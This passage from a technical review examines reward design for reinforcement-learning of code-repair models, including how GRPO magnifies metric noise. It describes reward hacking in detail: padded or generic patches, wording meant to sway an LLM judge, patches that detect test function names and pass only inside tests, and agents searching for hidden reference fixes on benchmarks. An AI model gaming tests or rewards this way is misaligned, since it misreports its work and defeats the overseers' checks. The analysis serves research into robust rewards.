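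### How GRPO enlarges small differences

Suppose four patches have rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58. The mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.0141, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Implementations that use the sample standard deviation get ±1.22.) Rewards of 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.30 would give the same advantages.

Differences of 0.02 can easily come from the metric itself. In the near miss for `copy_name`, changing one token lowered BLEU by 0.049, and a harmless change to the same token would lower it just as much. That drop lowers a mean of four terms by 0.012, almost one standard deviation in this group.

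A simple model shows when this matters. Treat each reward as the patch's real quality plus an independent error, and let $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ be their standard deviations within a group. The share of the advantages' variance that comes from error is then

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With $\sigma_e = 0.02$, this share is 1% if real quality varies by 0.20, 50% if it varies by 0.02, and 100% if all the patches are equally good. GRPO scales the advantages to the same overall size in all three cases. Random errors partly cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias toward the developer's wording does not.

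Designers can limit this in several ways. The table gives the top patch's advantage in each of the two groups above, and the bottom patch's advantage is the negative of that value.

| Rule | Rewards 0.62 to 0.58 | Rewards 0.90 to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Add 0.05 to the standard deviation | 0.31 | 1.14 |
| Round rewards to the nearest 0.1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Subtract the mean, do not divide | 0.02 | 0.30 |

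Nemotron-Cascade's cut-off at 0.5 would not change the first group, because all four rewards are above it. Rounding works there, but it can widen the gap between two close rewards. Rewards of 0.64 and 0.66 become 0.6 and 0.7, and the division then turns that gap into a full-sized advantage. Skipping groups with a small spread avoids this problem, provided the designer has some estimate of the metric's error.

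The most direct remedy is to leave out the division. SynthFix only subtracts the average reward of the other patches for the same prompt. It samples two patches per prompt, so each one's advantage is the difference between their rewards. GRPO would give the two patches +1 and −1 however small that difference, unless their rewards tied. The drawback is that the reward's scale now matters. A gate at −1 has more effect than one at 0, and bugs whose patches have widely spread scores have more influence on training.

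The penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as the KL penalty, also behaves differently without the division. Suppose training maximises the average reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the drift. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, two patches that start out equally likely and differ by 0.02 in reward end with a probability ratio of only $e^{0.2} = 1.22$. A difference of 0.30 gives a ratio of 20. The penalty thus keeps small reward differences from changing the policy much, while large ones still can. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ has roughly the same effect as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$, which makes the penalty about 70 times weaker in the first group above.

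The effect of the drift penalty also depends on which model the drift is measured from. Zhang and colleagues measure it from a frozen model, as GRPO normally does. The formula that Yang and colleagues print for SeCuRepair measures it from the policy that sampled the current patches. If their code does the same, the penalty slows each update but doesn't limit how far the policy can move over the whole run.

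None of these measures corrects a wrong ranking. If the near miss scores higher than the equivalent fix, a smaller advantage only makes the model learn the wrong preference more slowly.

### Partial credit in Signal Reshaping

Li and colleagues used a reward with only three levels, so scores could not differ by tiny amounts. They trained an agent to repair C and C++ code that failed to compile, using cases from an internal build system. The agent could read and edit files, run commands and compile the code, for up to 50 steps. They had no tests to check whether a repair that compiled also kept the intended behaviour.

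A patch gets 0 if it doesn't compile, 0.5 if it only compiles, and 1 if it also does the same thing as the developer's repair, as judged by the language model Kimi-K2.5. Before training, the team trimmed the developers' patches to the changes that fix the error and checked that the trimmed versions compiled. The median reference patch changes three lines in one file, and the median project has about 308,000 lines.

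Li and colleagues argue that the middle reward level, 0.5, limits what a patch can gain by compiling without a proper repair. But it does so only when the group also contains a correct patch, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. If half the patches in a group score 0.5 and the rest 0, those that merely compile get an advantage of +1, as much as correct patches get in a group split evenly between 1 and 0. This may still help early in training, when compiling is real progress.

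To test the middle level, the team continued training a partly trained model under different rewards. They used 400 held-out cases for evaluation and counted a patch as correct if it compiled and the judge accepted it.

| Reward after the shared checkpoint | Correct | Compiles | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 47.5% | 84.3% | – |
| Three levels | 48.0% | 86.3% | 23.5 |
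| Three levels, weighted steps | 53.0% | 89.8% | 17.0 |

The middle level made a difference of only two correct patches out of 400. It did more to raise the compile rate, which it rewards directly, and the share of attempts that ended normally. When the reward was for compiling alone, correctness stagnated or fell slightly.

The larger improvement came from weighting the agent's steps. GRPO alone credits every step of an attempt equally, whether the step fixed the bug or reopened a file the agent had already read. Li and colleagues had the judge give each step in a compiling attempt a score between 0 and 1. If the attempt has a positive advantage, each step's weight is its score divided by the attempt's average. For three equally long steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. If the advantage is negative, the same steps get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the least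 useful step gets the largest penalty.

These scores are not part of the reward, so they cannot change the ranking of the attempts. Adding them would again let one term dominate another and could favour attempts simply for having more steps.

The weighted run solved 36 cases that the unweighted run missed, but failed on 16 that the unweighted run solved. Chance variation between cases is unlikely to explain this difference ($p \approx 0.006$), but the test does not account for variation between training runs. Over the course of training, the share of correct patches rose from 38.5% to 53.5%.

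The same judge supplied both the reward and the evaluation, so the team had people check 400 compiling patches, half accepted by the judge and half rejected. The judge's verdicts matched theirs on 360. It wrongly accepted 24 patches, 11 of which only suppressed the error message, and wrongly rejected 16, including ten equivalent repairs that differed in form or location. Li and colleagues corrected for these errors, which raised the gain from step weighting from five points to 6.2. Applying the audit's error rates separately to accepted and rejected patches, which matches how the audit sampled them, gives a gain of about 4.3 points. Either way, the judge's errors alone don't explain the improvement.

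Li and colleagues also separated bad repairs from technical failures. If a container fails to start or compilation runs out of memory, the attempt does not directly update the model, but it still counts as a 0 in the group's mean and standard deviation. If three attempts score 0.5 and a fourth fails for technical reasons, the three each get an advantage of +0.58 even though their scores are the same. Leaving technical failures out of the statistics would avoid this, but the team kept them so that every group had the same size.

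### Credit for individual lines

*BoostAPR*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, assigns credit to the edited lines of a patch. The model first learns from repairs that include written reasoning and passed execution checks. Two reward models then learn from execution results. One scores whole patches, and the other estimates how much each edited line contributed. Finally, the policy trains with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm from which GRPO derives, and the second reward model shifts credit towards the lines it scores as decisive.

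BoostAPR solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 22.9 percentage points more than its base model. It also repaired 24.8% of the bugs in Defects4J, a Java benchmark, after training on Python, and 95.0% of those in QuixBugs, a set of small algorithmic programs. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the reward for whole patches. According to *BoostAPR*, the line-level model mainly helped with unfamiliar data and training efficiency, and its training labels were partly heuristic. These results support fine-grained credit less strongly than Li and colleagues' result does, perhaps because a patch has far fewer irrelevant parts than an agent's 20-step session.

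Execution can also locate the error more directly. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* runs a failing program and a correct one side by side, finds the first point where their behaviour differs, and concentrates the update there. Comparing the text with a reference patch also finds a first difference, but it would mark `!buf` as an error where the reference has `buf == NULL`, even though the two checks are equivalent.

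### SeCuRepair's warm start and curriculum

GRPO can only reinforce patches that the policy already writes, so the starting model also matters. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write reasoning and patches for vulnerable functions. The reasoning had to identify the type of vulnerability, trace its cause and plan a repair. They kept correctly formatted answers whose patches were similar to the reference by CodeBLEU, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these answers before reinforcement learning.

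With this warm start, the reward levelled off at 0.38, compared with 0.36 when training began from the original model. It also peaked 33% earlier and fluctuated less. The difference in final reward is small, and part of it may come from the filter, because selecting examples by CodeBLEU already trains the model to write patches that score well on the later reward, whether or not its reasoning has improved.

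Yang and colleagues tested the reasoning separately. Supervised fine-tuning on patches alone gave a CodeBLEU of 25.78%, while fine-tuning on the same data with reasoning gave 27.57%. This is better evidence that the reasoning itself contributes, although CodeBLEU measures only similarity to the reference patch.

They also ordered the reinforcement learning examples by difficulty, measured by the number of hunks in the reference patch. The first stage contains repairs with one or two hunks, the second adds those with three to five, and the third adds the rest. Earlier examples stay in the training set so that the policy doesn't forget them. The first stage includes two-hunk repairs because preliminary runs on single hunks alone produced a model that made overly local changes.

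This curriculum raised CodeBLEU by a relative 2.97%, or about one point of SeCuRepair's final score of 36.13% on BigVul. The gain was 4.24% for functions with two to ten hunks and 9.46% for those with more than ten, where a curriculum should help most. But the curriculum run also started from the previous experiment's checkpoint, so extra training may account for some of the improvement. The number of hunks is also only a rough measure of difficulty. Renaming a variable in six places is easy, while a one-line fix to an integer overflow can require working out the largest value an attacker could supply.

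## How a model can raise the score without a better fix

Warm starts and curricula change which patches a policy samples, but GRPO still reinforces any patch that the reward overrates. The reward's formula determines which exploits can earn an undeserved score. Researchers have shown policies moving towards some of these exploits during training as the reward rose. They have seen others only in a trained model's output, where the behaviour may have another cause. The formula would also reward some exploits that nobody seems to have reported a policy using.

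### Adding code the fix does not need

SeCuRepair's tree and data-flow terms measure only recall, the share of the reference that the patch reproduces. If the reference has 10 subtrees and a patch contains all 10 plus 20 others, the patch still scores 10/10 on tree similarity.

BLEU and control-flow similarity partly make up for this, because their formulas also take the patch's size into account.

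The function `store`, which writes a value `v` through a pointer `p`, shows how much these terms offset each other. The developer fixed it by adding a null check, `if (p == NULL) return -1;`. Suppose the policy can't determine whether the right fix is this check or a range check, `if (v < 0) return -1;`. Suppose also that callers need to store negative numbers, so the range check breaks the function. The table compares whole functions and counts every data-flow edge.

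| Added to the function | BLEU | Tree | Data flow | Control flow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Null check and range check | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Range check | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

By hand count, the reference function has 14 different subtrees. The extra check changes the two that contain it, the function's body and the function as a whole, so tree similarity falls to 12/14. Adding more checks in the same place doesn't lower it further. With three range checks after the null check, BLEU falls to 0.50 and control-flow similarity to 0.88, but the mean is 0.81, still above the score for the range check alone. Control-flow similarity stays above 0.72 no matter how many of these checks the policy adds.

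Surplus code never scores higher than an exact copy of the reference, so it can help only as a hedge when the model is unsure which check the developer used. If the two checks are equally likely, choosing one scores (1.00 + 0.79)/2 = 0.89 on average. Adding both also scores 0.89, so SeCuRepair's equal weights favor neither option. With the weights that Ren and colleagues recommended for CodeBLEU, which put 80% on the two recall terms, adding both scores 0.89 and choosing one scores 0.85. The result also depends on how the scorer counts data flow. If it keeps only a set of variable pairs, as SeCuRepair's formula suggests, the wrong check may lose nothing on that term, in which case choosing one check scores higher on average.

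Annotators in SeCuRepair's study found surplus code in patches, but nobody has shown that the reward caused it. Yang and colleagues had four annotators compare 309 patches from each of three systems with the developers' fixes and score them from 1 to 5. Of SeCuRepair's patches, 124 scored 3, the grade for partial fixes that are incomplete or contain superfluous logic. The annotators said the problems at this level included partially applied fixes, fixes mixed with faulty refactoring, and over-defensive fixes, such as excessive null checks that may change the intended behaviour.

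A recall-only reward would encourage over-defensive fixes. But the annotators didn't rate the model from before reinforcement learning, so there is no way to tell whether the excessive checks became more common during it. The study also doesn't count each kind of fault. Patches that scored 4 also often had too many comments, and no term in the reward favors comments unless the developer wrote the same ones. The extra comments probably came from somewhere else, perhaps the GPT-5 mini answers used for the warm start, and the excessive checks may have come from there too.

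The usual remedy is to replace recall with an F-score, which combines it with precision, the share of the patch that matches the reference:

$$F = \frac{2\,|S(\hat{y}) \cap S(y)|}{|S(\hat{y})| + |S(y)|}$$

The patch with 10 matching subtrees and 20 others now scores 20/40 = 0.5. In the `store` example, using F-scores for the tree and data-flow terms lowers the score of the patch with both checks to 0.84. Choosing one check still earns 0.89 on average, so a model no longer gains by including both.

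Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026) used a similar correction in *STAR* to train small language models to call functions. Their reward divides by the size of the union of the predicted and reference calls, so a response with the one correct call and two needless ones scores 1/3. On ACEBench, a function-calling test, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% after training on this reward and 35.7% after training on a pass-or-fail reward. On a second benchmark, the two scores differed by less than a point. Ni and colleagues did not test a recall-only version, so the results show that such a reward can work but not how much the correction contributed.

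An F-score also penalises useful code that the developer didn't write. Adding one more subtree adds 1 to the denominator and, if it matches with probability $p$, an average of $2p$ to the numerator, so it raises the expected score only if $p > F/2$. If a patch already scores 0.8, adding a subtree with less than a 40% chance of matching lowers the expected score, even if the subtree is a second check that the developer forgot. Under recall, any chance above zero raises the expected score. Replacing recall with an F-score therefore makes the policy more cautious about adding code.

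### Leaving most of the function alone

When a scorer compares whole functions, an unedited copy of the buggy function can outscore a failed repair. Suppose a GRPO group contains a perfect repair that scores 1, a copy that scores 0.92 and two failed attempts that score 0.84. The advantages are +1.51 for the repair, +0.30 for the copy and −0.90 for each failed attempt, so training makes both repairing and copying more likely. Similarly, a policy that fixes the first of two hunks in a patch can score higher on average by leaving the second unedited than by trying to fix it, unless it has a good chance of getting it right.

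The evidence again comes mostly from model outputs. Ye and colleagues saw repair models return faulty code unchanged, but those models were trained at the token level. The partially applied fixes in SeCuRepair's study also fit this explanation, though a model that missed part of the fault would produce the same patches. The overly local repairs in SeCuRepair's preliminary runs appeared during training, but Yang and colleagues blame the single-hunk training data. A model trained on such data could reasonably make more cautious edits even if the reward measured correctness perfectly.

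An obvious remedy is to measure improvement over the copy, with $s$ for the patch's score and $s_0$ for the copy's:

$$r = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

The group's rewards become 1, 0, −1 and −1. Under GRPO, however, the advantages stay the same, because every patch in a group has the same $s_0$ and the normalisation therefore cancels the adjustment.

Setting negative values to zero does change the advantages. The rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the repair gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. However, a correct but wordy repair may also get zero, like the working patch that scored less than the copy in the earlier 50-line example. The rule also removes the training signal from every group in which no patch beats the copy, which may be most groups early in training.

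A gate for unchanged code, like the one in Nemotron-Cascade, is gentler but easy to evade. If the rest of the reward were text similarity, a policy could add a blank line or a comment and get almost the full score for code that is otherwise unchanged. Comparing parsed code without comments would catch those edits, but it would miss a harmless change such as adding `x = x + 0`. Nobody seems to have reported a repair policy doing this.

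### Adding a familiar check whatever the fault

The `store` table also shows why a policy might insert a standard check without identifying the fault. The range check leaves the null pointer unguarded, but it raises the mean from 0.69 to 0.79. Most of the gain comes from BLEU, because the patch is now as long as the reference and shares `if (` and `return -1;` with it. The rest comes from the control-flow score, because the graph has the same shape with either check.

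Adding a needless null check lowers the reward when the developer fixed the function in another way. If the real fix had only changed `return 0` to `return 1`, the added check would lower the mean by about 0.17. Adding a useless check therefore raises the average reward only if developers added some check in more than about 63% of cases.

GRPO lowers this threshold to 50%. If a group contains only two kinds of patch, say three with a useless check and three without, the better-scoring kind gets +1 and the other −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.10 or 0.17, so the larger loss no longer outweighs the smaller gain. A policy can also add the check only where it is likely to raise the score. SeCuRepair's problem statement allows the prompt to include the vulnerability type, and a check is a much safer guess for a null-pointer fault than for a race between threads.

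The irrelevant pointer check in PairCode's case study and the excessive null checks in SeCuRepair's patches fit this pattern. Both were observed in outputs, but the reward may not have caused them, since a language model could have learned from ordinary code that null checks are common. SynthFix's repair-effect term directly rewards such checks.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into variants, two of which help distinguish this problem from ordinary noise. In the regressional variant, the highest scores are partly luck, so averaging over more examples helps. The causal variant applies when a model adds a familiar check. Such checks often accompany successful repairs in developers' patches, but adding one doesn't make a repair succeed. More training examples would only teach the policy more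 reliably that checks are common in good patches.

One countermeasure is to score each patch against several fixes for unrelated faults as well, and subtract the average of those scores from its score against its own reference. A generic check resembles many fixes, so it loses much of its credit. The extra comparisons take time, and the correction also lowers the reward for fixes to null-pointer faults, where a generic check may be right. Capping the credit for guards is faster, but it only stops a policy from adding many of them, because the first still earns its full reward.

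### Swaying a language-model judge

When the reward is a judge's probability of answering "YES", anything in the patch can change it, including text that has no effect on the program. A comment saying that the code prevents an overflow, a confidently worded error message or a function named `safe_copy` could raise that probability.

Wang and colleagues saw a version of this when training on human preferences between general answers. They trained the same policy with reward models of several sizes. With the smallest, which had 7 billion parameters, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest. They also found that small reward models' scores depended more on an answer's style than on its overall quality.

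They evaluated the policies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A language model compares the policy's answers with a baseline's. A second version of the score, with style control, is meant to separate an answer's substance from its length and formatting. The table shows three ways of training with the smallest reward model, each at its best checkpoint before training collapsed.

| Training method | Steps | ArenaHard | With style control |
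|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Same, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Averaging over all tokens gives a 2,000-token answer ten times the weight of a 200-token one in the update. Averaging within each answer removes this difference, and with that change both the ordinary score and the style-controlled score rose. With bounded rewards, the ordinary score rose by another 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8. These are small differences between single runs, but they suggest that a stable run can keep improving in style after the substance of its answers has stopped improving.

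The problem was hard to see on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two fixed answers. The smallest model scored 92.0% and the largest 95.2%. The smaller model's errors mattered much more once a policy could search for answers that exploited them.

This route is possible for patches, but nothing in Wang and colleagues' results shows that comments or wording swayed the judge. The patch judge in Nemotron-Cascade was a different and much larger model, and its prompt included the reference patch. A fixed answer format also leaves less room for length to matter, although a policy can still write long comments or rewrite more code than necessary. The repair training included no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing in the training objective would have discouraged these habits.

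The easiest defence is to remove comments before the judge reads the patch. A parser can do this reliably, but this also removes honest explanations of unusual code. Variable names and error messages can still contain persuasive wording, and replacing them with neutral labels would make the patch harder to understand. A larger judge may be less affected by such wording, as it was with general answers, but it takes more compute for every patch.

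Penalising an unwanted habit can backfire. Wang and colleagues tried a reward of −1 for programming answers whose reasoning mixed several human languages, and the model got worse at programming. They suggest that the penalty favoured wrong answers in groups where no answer was both correct and in a single language. In such a group, a correct answer in mixed languages would get −1, while a wrong one in a single language would get 0. A penalty for comments could likewise score a correct patch with a long comment below a wrong patch without one. Subtracting the penalty from the reward, instead of replacing the reward with it, would avoid this if the penalty is smaller than the gap in reward between correct and incorrect patches.

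### Copying the developer's habits

Every score based on one reference favours patches written the way the developer writes over others that work equally well. On the inserted line in `store`, writing `!p` instead of `p == NULL` lowered a correct patch's score by 0.34. The same bias affects error codes, messages, the choice of helper function and the order of independent checks. A policy that has already learned how to fix a fault can therefore keep raising its reward by learning how the developer would have written the fix.

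Supervised repair models show how much of a similarity score may depend on such habits. Yang and colleagues retrained existing models with no project appearing in both the training and test sets. CodeBLEU was 21 to 30% lower than with a random split, and exact matches were 88 to 90% lower. Most of the exact matches had evidently depended on seeing other code from the same project. Project-specific functions and data types probably also explain part of the drop, since a model cannot use a helper function it has never seen. These models learned by imitation, so the result shows that models pick up local habits, but not that a similarity reward strengthens them.

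Copying style does little harm by itself, and maintainers may even prefer it. It is more dangerous for a policy to learn to copy changes unrelated to the fault. In the earlier example of a commit with two necessary lines and eight for an unrelated feature, a patch with only the necessary lines scores 0.33, while one that also guesses four of the unrelated lines scores 2 × 6/(6 + 10) = 0.75. Such a reward would also encourage refactoring alongside the repair. SeCuRepair's annotators did find fixes mixed with faulty refactoring, but they couldn't tell whether the policy had learned this from bundled commits.

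Removing the unrelated changes from the references solves that part of the problem, but it takes expert time for every patch. Differences in style need another remedy, such as comparing each patch with several correct versions and keeping the highest score. Somebody has to produce and check the extra versions, and each one gives wrong patches another text to resemble, so near misses score higher along with equivalent fixes.

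### Has similarity risen while correctness fell?

No published repair run appears to have raised a structural reward while lowering the share of patches that pass tests. The closest case comes from school mathematics. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve word problems by writing programs in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and logical rules. Each problem had a reference program and a known numerical answer.

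Their basic reward combined the correctness of the answer with checks on syntax and format. A second version added a score for similarity to the reference program, which averaged two measures. The first compared vectors that a neural network computed for the two programs. The second was the share of the reference's predicate names (roughly, its function names) that also occurred in the model's program. Like SeCuRepair's tree term, this measure divided by the reference's total alone, so extra names in the model's program didn't lower it.

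They trained the model under four prompts and tested it on 375 problems. The table shows results with one attempt per problem, before and after adding the similarity term to the reward.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 77.9% → 80.3% | 3.2% → 17.6% |
| Fixed code layout | 85.3% → 73.6% | 5.6% → 29.1% |
| Every number as a named fact | 34.4% → 33.1% | 31.2% → 33.3% |
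| Review before answering | 74.4% → 79.7% | 1.6% → 4.5% |

Similarity rose under all four prompts. Accuracy fell by 44 problems out of 375 under the second prompt and by five under the third, but rose under the other two. The drop of 44 is too large for the choice of test problems to explain, but each figure comes from one training run, and another run might have given a different result.

The reward made such a trade possible. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong number earned 1, while the similarity term ranged from 0.5 to 2. If the training code simply adds the terms, a wrong program with a similarity of 0.8 gets 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, which is more than the 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 that a correct program with very low similarity gets.

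Mellgren and colleagues suggest that the drop came from the difficulty of meeting several goals at once, so it isn't a clear case of reward gaming. They use the term reward hacking for the basic reward instead, because under it the model reasoned in ordinary language and wrote a program that did little more than state the result. In one example, the model worked out in prose that somebody had ten cakes left to bake, and its whole program was `C = 10`. The answers were right, but the programs no longer showed the reasoning that the researchers wanted to check. Adding similarity to the reward may have pushed the model towards writing real programs, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

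A third version of the reward was meant to stop this. It gave credit for helper predicates and arithmetic constraints, up to a cap for each, and cut the structural part of the reward to a fifth when a program simply stated a number. Under the fixed-layout prompt, the share of programs with the intended structure rose from 3.2% to 66.9%, but accuracy fell from 73.6% to 64.3%. Under the minimal prompt, almost no programs had that structure even with this reward, and accuracy rose slightly.

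By contrast, the policies in the two repair runs with test results, Nemotron-Cascade and SWE-RL, solved more issues after training than before. Neither run used a reward based on syntax trees, data flow or control flow. SeCuRepair did, for up to 20 passes through its training data, but Yang and colleagues had no tests to show whether more patches worked as the reward rose.

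## When tests can be run: what they add and how they fail

A test runs the patched program on a chosen input and checks the result, so the wording of the patch doesn't affect the score. But a test suite covers only some of the possible inputs, and a wrong patch that gives the right results on those inputs gets the full reward.

The function `copy_name`, which needed a null check after `malloc`, shows both what tests add and how they fail. Suppose its ordinary tests copy a few short names, and a security test calls it with `n` = 1000 while forcing `malloc` to fail. The table compares each version's test results with the number of tokens it shares with the developer's 53-token version.

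| Change to the function | Correct? | Ordinary tests | Security test | Tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if (buf == NULL) return NULL;` | yes | pass | pass | 53 |
| `if (buf != NULL) { … }` around the writes | yes | pass | pass | 49 |
| `if (src == NULL) return NULL;` | no | pass | fail | 52 |
| `if (n == 1000) return NULL;` | no | pass | pass | 51 |
| None | no | pass | fail | 44 |

The security test passes the equivalent fix and fails the near miss, whereas token matching ranks the near miss higher. But the patch that checks for `n == 1000` also passes, even though it still crashes when `malloc` fails for any other length and now rejects valid 1,000-byte names. Token matching doesn't catch this patch either, since it scores the patch higher than the equivalent fix. Without the security test, all five versions pass, so GRPO gets no training signal.

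Tests can also reject correct patches, for example by requiring an error message that the task never mentions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that most of the hard problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions.

### Patches that delete functionality

Repair researchers ran into weak test suites well before they used language models. GenProg, RSRepair and AE generated many candidate patches and kept those that passed a program's tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches earlier papers had reported for these systems. Most didn't produce the right output even on the test inputs, and had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation infrastructure. The overwhelming majority were incorrect, each equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality.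 Deleting a feature can remove a crash it causes, and a test suite that never checks the feature will not detect the loss.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that only deletes functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as the three earlier systems, and at least as many that passed the tests. They also analysed ClearView, which patches running programs so that they survive attacks. It successfully patched 9 of the 10 vulnerabilities used to evaluate it, but Qi and colleagues could confirm only that at least four of those patches were correct. An exploit test normally checks only that the program survives the attack, which is a weaker standard than a correct repair.

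### How often current tests accept wrong patches

Weak tests matter more when they also provide the training reward. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) reports that 24 of 39 representative models for resolving software issues used reinforcement learning.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests accept wrong patches. The main audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from the Python projects Astropy and Django. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and asked for patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. Of the 127 patches Rajan ran, 25 passed, across 14 tasks.

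A model asked to cheat may still write a correct fix, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were essentially copies of the reference. On the other 11, or 22.4% of the 49 tasks, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference. One such patch searched the call stack for the names of the test functions and changed its behaviour only inside those tests. Another applied a database's security settings only when the file names matched the ones in the test.

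A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more such patches. The table shows the share of tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently from the reference. Sonnet 5.5's figures are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Different on any tested input | Different on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
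| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The middle column probably overstates the problem, because a patch can differ from the reference on an unusual input and still be acceptable. A person who read Sonnet 4's patches found a clear hack for 16.3% of the tasks. The last row is closest to reinforcement learning, where a policy isn't normally shown the reference, though it isn't normally asked to cheat either. Rajan repeated the attack on R2E-Gym, a collection of runnable training tasks, and found that 2 to 4 of 16 usable tasks accepted a wrong patch. The count is a range because, for two tasks, the run hadn't stored enough of the patches to check them properly.

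These rates show how often a determined attacker can get wrong patches past the tests. To see how often wrong patches pass when a model is only trying to do the task, Rajan checked patches that had already passed the tests in public training sets and on a leaderboard.

| Source of the passing patches | Patches checked | Wrong, according to model reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 6.9% |
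| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 384 | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE benchmark, top five models | 1,344 | 0.9% |

The DeepSWE benchmark shares its name with Together AI's agent. In the SWE-smith data, 19.4% of the patches gave a different result from the reference on a case described in the issue, but the reviewer considered most of these differences harmless or unclear. Language models made all the judgements in this table, and combining two reviewers' verdicts on the SWE-smith data gives a rate from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how they are combined. The last two rows are lower bounds, because Rajan counted only patches that several reviews agreed were wrong.

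Some of the errors affected security. One accepted patch removed a login service's checks for HTTPS and the signature method. In two of the Open-SWE-Traces tasks, the developer had bundled unrelated work with the fix, and the tests checked only the unrelated work, so a patch that ignored the issue got the full reward. Bundled commits can therefore distort tests as well as similarity scores.

If these figures are roughly right, most patches that pass the tests are correct, even though an attacker could often have passed without a correct fix. Reinforcement learning could still make incorrect passing patches more common, since it reinforces any exploit the policy finds. There is little evidence on this. Rajan cites a preregistered GRPO experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which training with leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. A policy has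 many more ways to pass repository tasks without a fix, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Writing better tests

Tests added to reject wrong patches can also reject correct ones. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 tasks and ran each one on the reference patch, which is the developer's own fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference. Some imported a module incorrectly. Another required a function that encodes HTML characters to decode them instead. A reward that included these tests would penalise the developer's fix and most other correct patches.

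Running each new test on the reference removes these errors, but a test can pass on the reference and still accept the incorrect patch it was meant to reject. A language model judged that a test blocked its target patch in 61 cases that Rajan could check by running the code, and 30 of those judgments were wrong. In the run without the reference check, the model classified seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

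A more recent version of the procedure worked much better. Rajan found 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data and, for 290 of them, obtained tests that passed on the reference and failed on the wrong fix. Model-written tests can therefore do better than Sonnet 4's 61.9%, but that figure is still a good reason to run every new test before using it in a reward.

The reference patch is useful even when a designer has tests and doesn't want to reward similarity, because running the tests on it can expose a broken test. This doesn't expose a test that is too narrow, since a test that requires the developer's exact error message passes on the developer's patch.

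### Searching for the answer

An agent with access to a repository could pass the tests by finding and copying the developer's fix. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models try this by giving nine models 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with the answers removed and the network blocked.

Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model tried, and more models tended to try on harder tasks. Models typically began searching after an honest attempt had stalled. Some recognised that they were probably in a benchmark and kept searching. Claude Opus 4.8, a baseline, was an exception. Gui flagged it on only one task, where it inspected the installed packages to repair a build system, and considered this ordinary engineering. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT models.

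Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut from training environments that contained the answers. This is plausible, but the study did not compare models trained with and without such leaks. Cheating is also hard to distinguish from ordinary work, since a programmer might inspect installed libraries for good reasons. No search could succeed, so the results show that models try to find the answer, but not how often real training rewards them for it.

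A similarity reward wouldn't stop a model from copying the reference patch, because the copy would get a perfect similarity score as well as pass the tests. The policies in SWE-RL and SeCuRepair couldn't search for the reference because they wrote each patch in one response without tools. An agent trained on the same reward with access to the repository could search for it.

Comparing patches with the reference doesn't reliably reveal copying either. When Sonnet 5.5 attempted the SWE-bench tasks without seeing the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched it apart from trivial differences. The model may have memorized some of these fixes in training, but for a small bug the developer's fix may be the shortest patch that works.

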